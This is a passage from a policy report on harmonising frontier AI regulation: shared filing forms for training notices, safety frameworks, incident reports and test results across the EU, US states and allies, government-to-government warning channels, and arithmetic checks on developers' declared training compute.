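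Under this approach, Congress could override state laws with something weaker. The state clauses avoid this risk by accepting a federal rule only if it is at least as strict as the state's own. In March 2026, the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would override state AI laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Copying the state laws into federal law could also make the rules harder to update. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California can easily update SB 53 because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree. The group wants any federal law to let an agency change which models the law covers and which incidents companies must report. This seems right, since definitions in this field can become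 outdated within a year. Anthropic (2026) proposed a stronger role for an agency in its June framework, which would make developers answer to a government body with authority to act on their test results.

The heads of the three leading American developers each published a plan that summer. They did not write a joint proposal, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that all three wanted outside testing before release and American leadership. They disagreed about who should have the final say:

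- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a release from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body under federal supervision, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum, led by the US, that certifies countries as well as companies.

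Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling in the United States. The body would define a frontier model by its scores on regularly updated benchmarks instead of by training compute. A performance-based definition works for reporting test results but not for giving advance notice of a training run, because the model has no scores before it is trained.

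In July the White House was reviewing a proposal of this type. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI officials from two government agencies, raises several objections. Companies may influence the evaluators they fund, a conflict of interest like the one rating agencies had before the 2008 crisis, when bond issuers paid them for ratings. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies, and its findings could be national security secrets, which FINRA has never had to handle. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will also be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry judge international standards.

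The reluctance of allies matters most for compatibility. The AI Office is unlikely to rely on a test it had no part in designing. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends separating the people who write the standards from those who run the tests, and not letting industry fund the writing. Allied governments could help write the standards without gaining access to American secrets. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly calls for governments and civil society to take part in the forum that AI executives pitched to G7 leaders in June, and for its results to be enforceable.

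Altman's forum would give allies a reason to join. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his promise to make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". After the export controls of June 2026, allies may also see the promise as a threat. It is unclear whether China would be a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI supported a body that included China, but PYMNTS described the proposal to the G7 as a coalition without China, "a kind of NATO for AI".

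Axios also reports a fear that all three plans could entrench the companies that proposed them, because the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process and start-ups do not.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave each government to supervise its own companies. Countries would restrict trade in AI products and chips with jurisdictions that lacked a certificate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules, with access to advanced chips as the main incentive. The agency would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes, though Belfield accepts that building such institutions may take years or decades.

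Certification would spare a developer from reporting to every government, because each would rely on the developer's home regulator. But foreign governments would learn only that the home country's system works in general, which is little help to a country where a particular model has just broken into a hospital's computer network. It is also hard to see who could withhold chips from the United States, since it designs most of the advanced ones and is home to most frontier developers.

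### A different method for each report

Governments don't have to wait for any of these institutions. The best method depends on the type of report.

A common form would work well for notice of a training run. It would give the developer's name, the expected compute, how compute is counted and the planned dates. Each government could compare the compute figure with its own threshold, so the EU could keep 10^25 and another country could choose 10^26. A company could complete the form quickly. The main obstacle is that no other allied government has decided to require notice. Treating another country's notice as equivalent wouldn't help, because a government that wants advance warning needs to receive the notice itself.

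**Safety frameworks** are ready to be harmonised. CSIS compared nine texts, including six state bills, the EU's Code and the Seoul commitments, and all nine call for a published safety framework, an assessment of the model's risks and measures to reduce them. A company could write one framework and add the extra risks the EU covers, so most of the cost would come from testing for those risks. One possible obstacle is that New York can fine a large developer for breaking a framework it wrote. A company might put the EU material in a separate annex because it worries that its promises to the EU would become enforceable in New York.

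Governments can share a form for incident reports without first agreeing on a definition of an incident. The first page would contain the basic facts that the three states require, and the company would tick a box for each legal definition it thinks the incident meets. Companies could send the root-cause analysis for the EU later, and the state laws already let them amend their reports. The form would take little effort to use, but getting governments to agree on which incidents count would be harder.

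A common form should also show what a company has left out. CalMatters (2025) reports that even California's legislators may receive incident reports without the parts that companies call trade secrets. A foreign regulator reading the same version might not know anything was missing. The state laws already require companies to explain the redactions in documents they publish, and the same rule would work for a common form.

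The states could also make their incident statistics comparable. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the state's first anonymised summary of incidents by 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that, so both states have time to adopt California's categories or agree on better ones.

**Test results** need a common reporting format now, and countries could recognize each other's results later. The format would include the model version and the test settings that the institutes' joint exercises found to matter. Mutual recognition requires much more, as the history of chemical and aircraft testing suggests, and there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Testing would be expensive because large tests need computing power and scarce experts. Hassabis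 expects industry to pay most of the cost. The American testing institute, CAISI, already has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. Secrecy law and export controls are the main obstacles to sharing its findings.

Governments should generally not exchange security details, such as how a company protects its model weights, because a collection of files on every leading developer's defences would be very useful to a thief. In most cases, it would be enough for an independent auditor to certify that a company meets a named level of protection, and for other governments to accept that certificate under a mutual recognition agreement.

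RAND, a research institute, has defined five security levels that could help make reports compatible. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met even the third. The text from the Illinois General Assembly offers a model for inspections. It lets a developer require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises, and restrict note-taking and copying. The developer would pay for an audit every year. Governments would first have to agree on the levels and on who may carry out the audits.

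### The same training run with a shared filing

Suppose the EU, the three states and South Korea all accept a shared filing for the Californian company's training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The company keeps one file in several parts and sends each authority only the parts that its law entitles it to receive. This requires no central database, which would give spies another target.

| Stage | Separate filings | Shared filing | What stays separate |
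|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Compute notice to the EU; disclosure statements to New York and Illinois | One company record, plus the compute notice for the EU | State fees; the states still get no notice of the run |
| Internal use | Risk summaries to California, New York and Illinois | One summary every three months | The EU has no matching routine summary |
| Release | Public transparency report; EU model report; risk results for Korea | One model report with a public version | EU training-content summary, customer documentation and representative; US federal review |
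| After an incident | Up to four American reports and one to the EU | One short notice, then a full report | Each authority's definition and its decision on what to do |
| Every year from 2028 | Illinois audit | No change | The whole audit |

Up to the release, the company would make four submissions instead of nine. That count assumes that the company submits one round of internal-use summaries and that Korea's ministry accepts the model report as evidence of risk management. It excludes the framework and the documents that only the EU requires. The reduction is fairly modest because several of the nine submissions were near copies. New York and Illinois also accept a transparency report that forms part of a larger document, such as the "system card" many developers already publish with a new model.

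Deadlines are easy to combine. A company would meet every deadline in the EU's Code and the state laws by filing a first notice within 24 hours if lives are at risk, within two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within 72 hours otherwise. Its lawyers would still have to decide which definitions each incident met.

A shared filing might help officials more than the company. At present, the AI Office and an American agency could read reports on the same model without realising that the reports described different versions or counted compute differently. With a shared filing, both would have the same version number and compute figure.

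The OECD is a sensible choice to maintain the form because it already runs the Hiroshima questionnaire and has proposed a common incident form. Industry could also provide drafts. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort to make safety practices work across companies and jurisdictions. But regulators should decide which fields are compulsory, since a company has an interest in leaving out the awkward ones.

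### What a channel between governments would need

Even with a shared filing, the developer still has to send the report to each government. Sometimes one government will need to warn another directly, for instance when the developer has no duty to report to the country in danger. Current laws make this awkward. New York might be able to share an incident report abroad, but Illinois copied California's list of recipients, which includes no foreign governments. A warning from California to Australia would probably have to go through the US federal government.

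An agreement would first have to settle confidentiality. The reports New York passes on are exempt from its own public-records law, but the state can't exempt them from a foreign one, so the receiving government would need a matching exemption. Both sides should name the offices that may read the reports, keep a record of who opens them, and forbid sharing them with a third country unless the sender agrees.

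Limits on how a shared report may be used are harder to write. Developers will object if a safety report can reach trade negotiators, competition authorities or officials who support a rival company, but the agreement can forbid this. It is more difficult to decide whether a regulator may use the report to enforce its own rules. If the AI Office could fine a company on the basis of a report from CAISI, American developers would tell CAISI less. If the AI Office had to ignore the report, it would be overlooking a possible violation. A reasonable compromise would let the AI Office question the developer because of the report, but require it to gather its own evidence before imposing a fine.

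The agreement also needs a rule on classified content. For each warning, a government could send its partner a short unclassified notice giving the model, the date, the type and seriousness of the danger, and a person to contact. Any classified details would go separately to officials with security clearance. If even the type of danger were classified, the sender should still have to tell its partner that a finding exists, so that the partner knows to ask. The US government could issue a standing licence in advance for technical details that fall under export controls.

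The Medicare breach suggests how much time this might save. If OpenAI had been required to report it to an American agency within 72 hours of 12 August 2026, and the agency had been required to pass on the warning within a day, Australia would have known by 16 August, 25 days earlier than it did. The channel would have been useless without OpenAI's duty to report, because American officials can't forward a report they haven't received.

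### Can anyone check the compute figure?

One objection to a shared form is that it would only spread an unverified number to more governments. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU's rules and the former American scheme both rely on compute figures from developers, and neither created an independent technical way to check them. The same is true of SB 53's threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims, and argues that the state needs a stronger verification system.

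Simple arithmetic can catch a large lie. A common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its theoretical peak. The Californian company's run would need about 125,000 chips of that power, working at 40% of their peak. Over 69 days, their theoretical maximum would be:

125,000 × 10^15 × 6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10^26 operations

The company's report of 3 × 10^26 is 40% of that maximum, which is plausible for a large run. If the company instead reported 9 × 10^25 to stay below the American threshold, it would be claiming that its expensive chips had worked at only 12% of their peak, and an auditor would want to know why.

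For this calculation, the auditor needs reliable figures for the number of chips and how long they ran. Cloud companies already record both for billing. Ansari rates these records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspection as usable now. A facility with 125,000 such chips would draw roughly 125 megawatts, which is hard to hide from the electricity supplier. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their training.

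Better tools are years away. Chips could keep a tamper-resistant count of their own operations, but Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Existing secure-processing features can't yet certify a run that uses thousands of chips together.

International cooperation would help even with the simple checks. Suppose 40% of the company's chips are in its European data centre. Inspectors there could confirm about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but would have to rely on the developer's figure for the other 1.8 × 10^26. If each government checked the machines on its own territory and accepted the other's count, both could verify the total. Governments could also trust a foreign inspector to count chips and hours far more easily than to judge whether a model is dangerous.

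*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden computing capacity becomes impractical as facilities get smaller. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% of peak performance, a 10-megawatt facility would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in about 29 days, and 10^26 in about 290. A developer might therefore complete an undeclared run above the EU threshold without satellites detecting the facility.

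Hidden training runs matter more for a treaty with a rival than for reports among allies. A company that wants to sell its model in Europe would have to explain where the model came from, and its investors, employees, chip suppliers and customers know that it trains models. It has easier ways to stay under a compute threshold without hiding anything, and Ansari lists several, including distillation and expanding a smaller model after its initial training. Even a perfect compute meter would not solve that problem, because the figure would be accurate but the model would be more capable than the figure suggests.

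The objection is a good reason to add checks to the shared filing, but the filing would still have value despite it. Much of the filing has nothing to do with compute, and a 20% error in the compute figure would not change a developer's duties for a model far above every threshold.

### Differences that only politicians can settle

Some incompatibilities exist because legislatures want different things. For example, the American states use a revenue test, and the EU does not. A shared form can record both compute and revenue, but legislatures would still have to decide whether a start-up with a very powerful model should have to publish a safety framework.

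The definition of harm is also a political choice. EU officials who received only the incidents that meet the narrower American definition would miss many that European law is meant to cover. If Illinois adopted the European definition, its officials would have to read reports on matters its legislature left out.

Early versions of New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, and California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but both states removed it before the final text. Illinois kept its requirement. CSIS notes that outside audits are controversial in Europe too. New York and California are unlikely to accept an audit requirement just to make their reporting compatible.

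Amodei and Hassabis disagree about whether a government agency should start out with the power to block a model's release. Two countries could share every test result and still make opposite decisions about the same model, as countries sometimes do with pesticides.

Advance notice of training is the easiest of these differences to remove. California could require any developer that notifies the European Commission to send the state a copy. The notice is short, the company has already written it, and the state has an office that handles confidential reports. The state would still not learn about models that developers never intend to sell in Europe. For other models, the requirement would add almost no work, so if California's legislators decide against it, it will be because they don't think the state needs the information.
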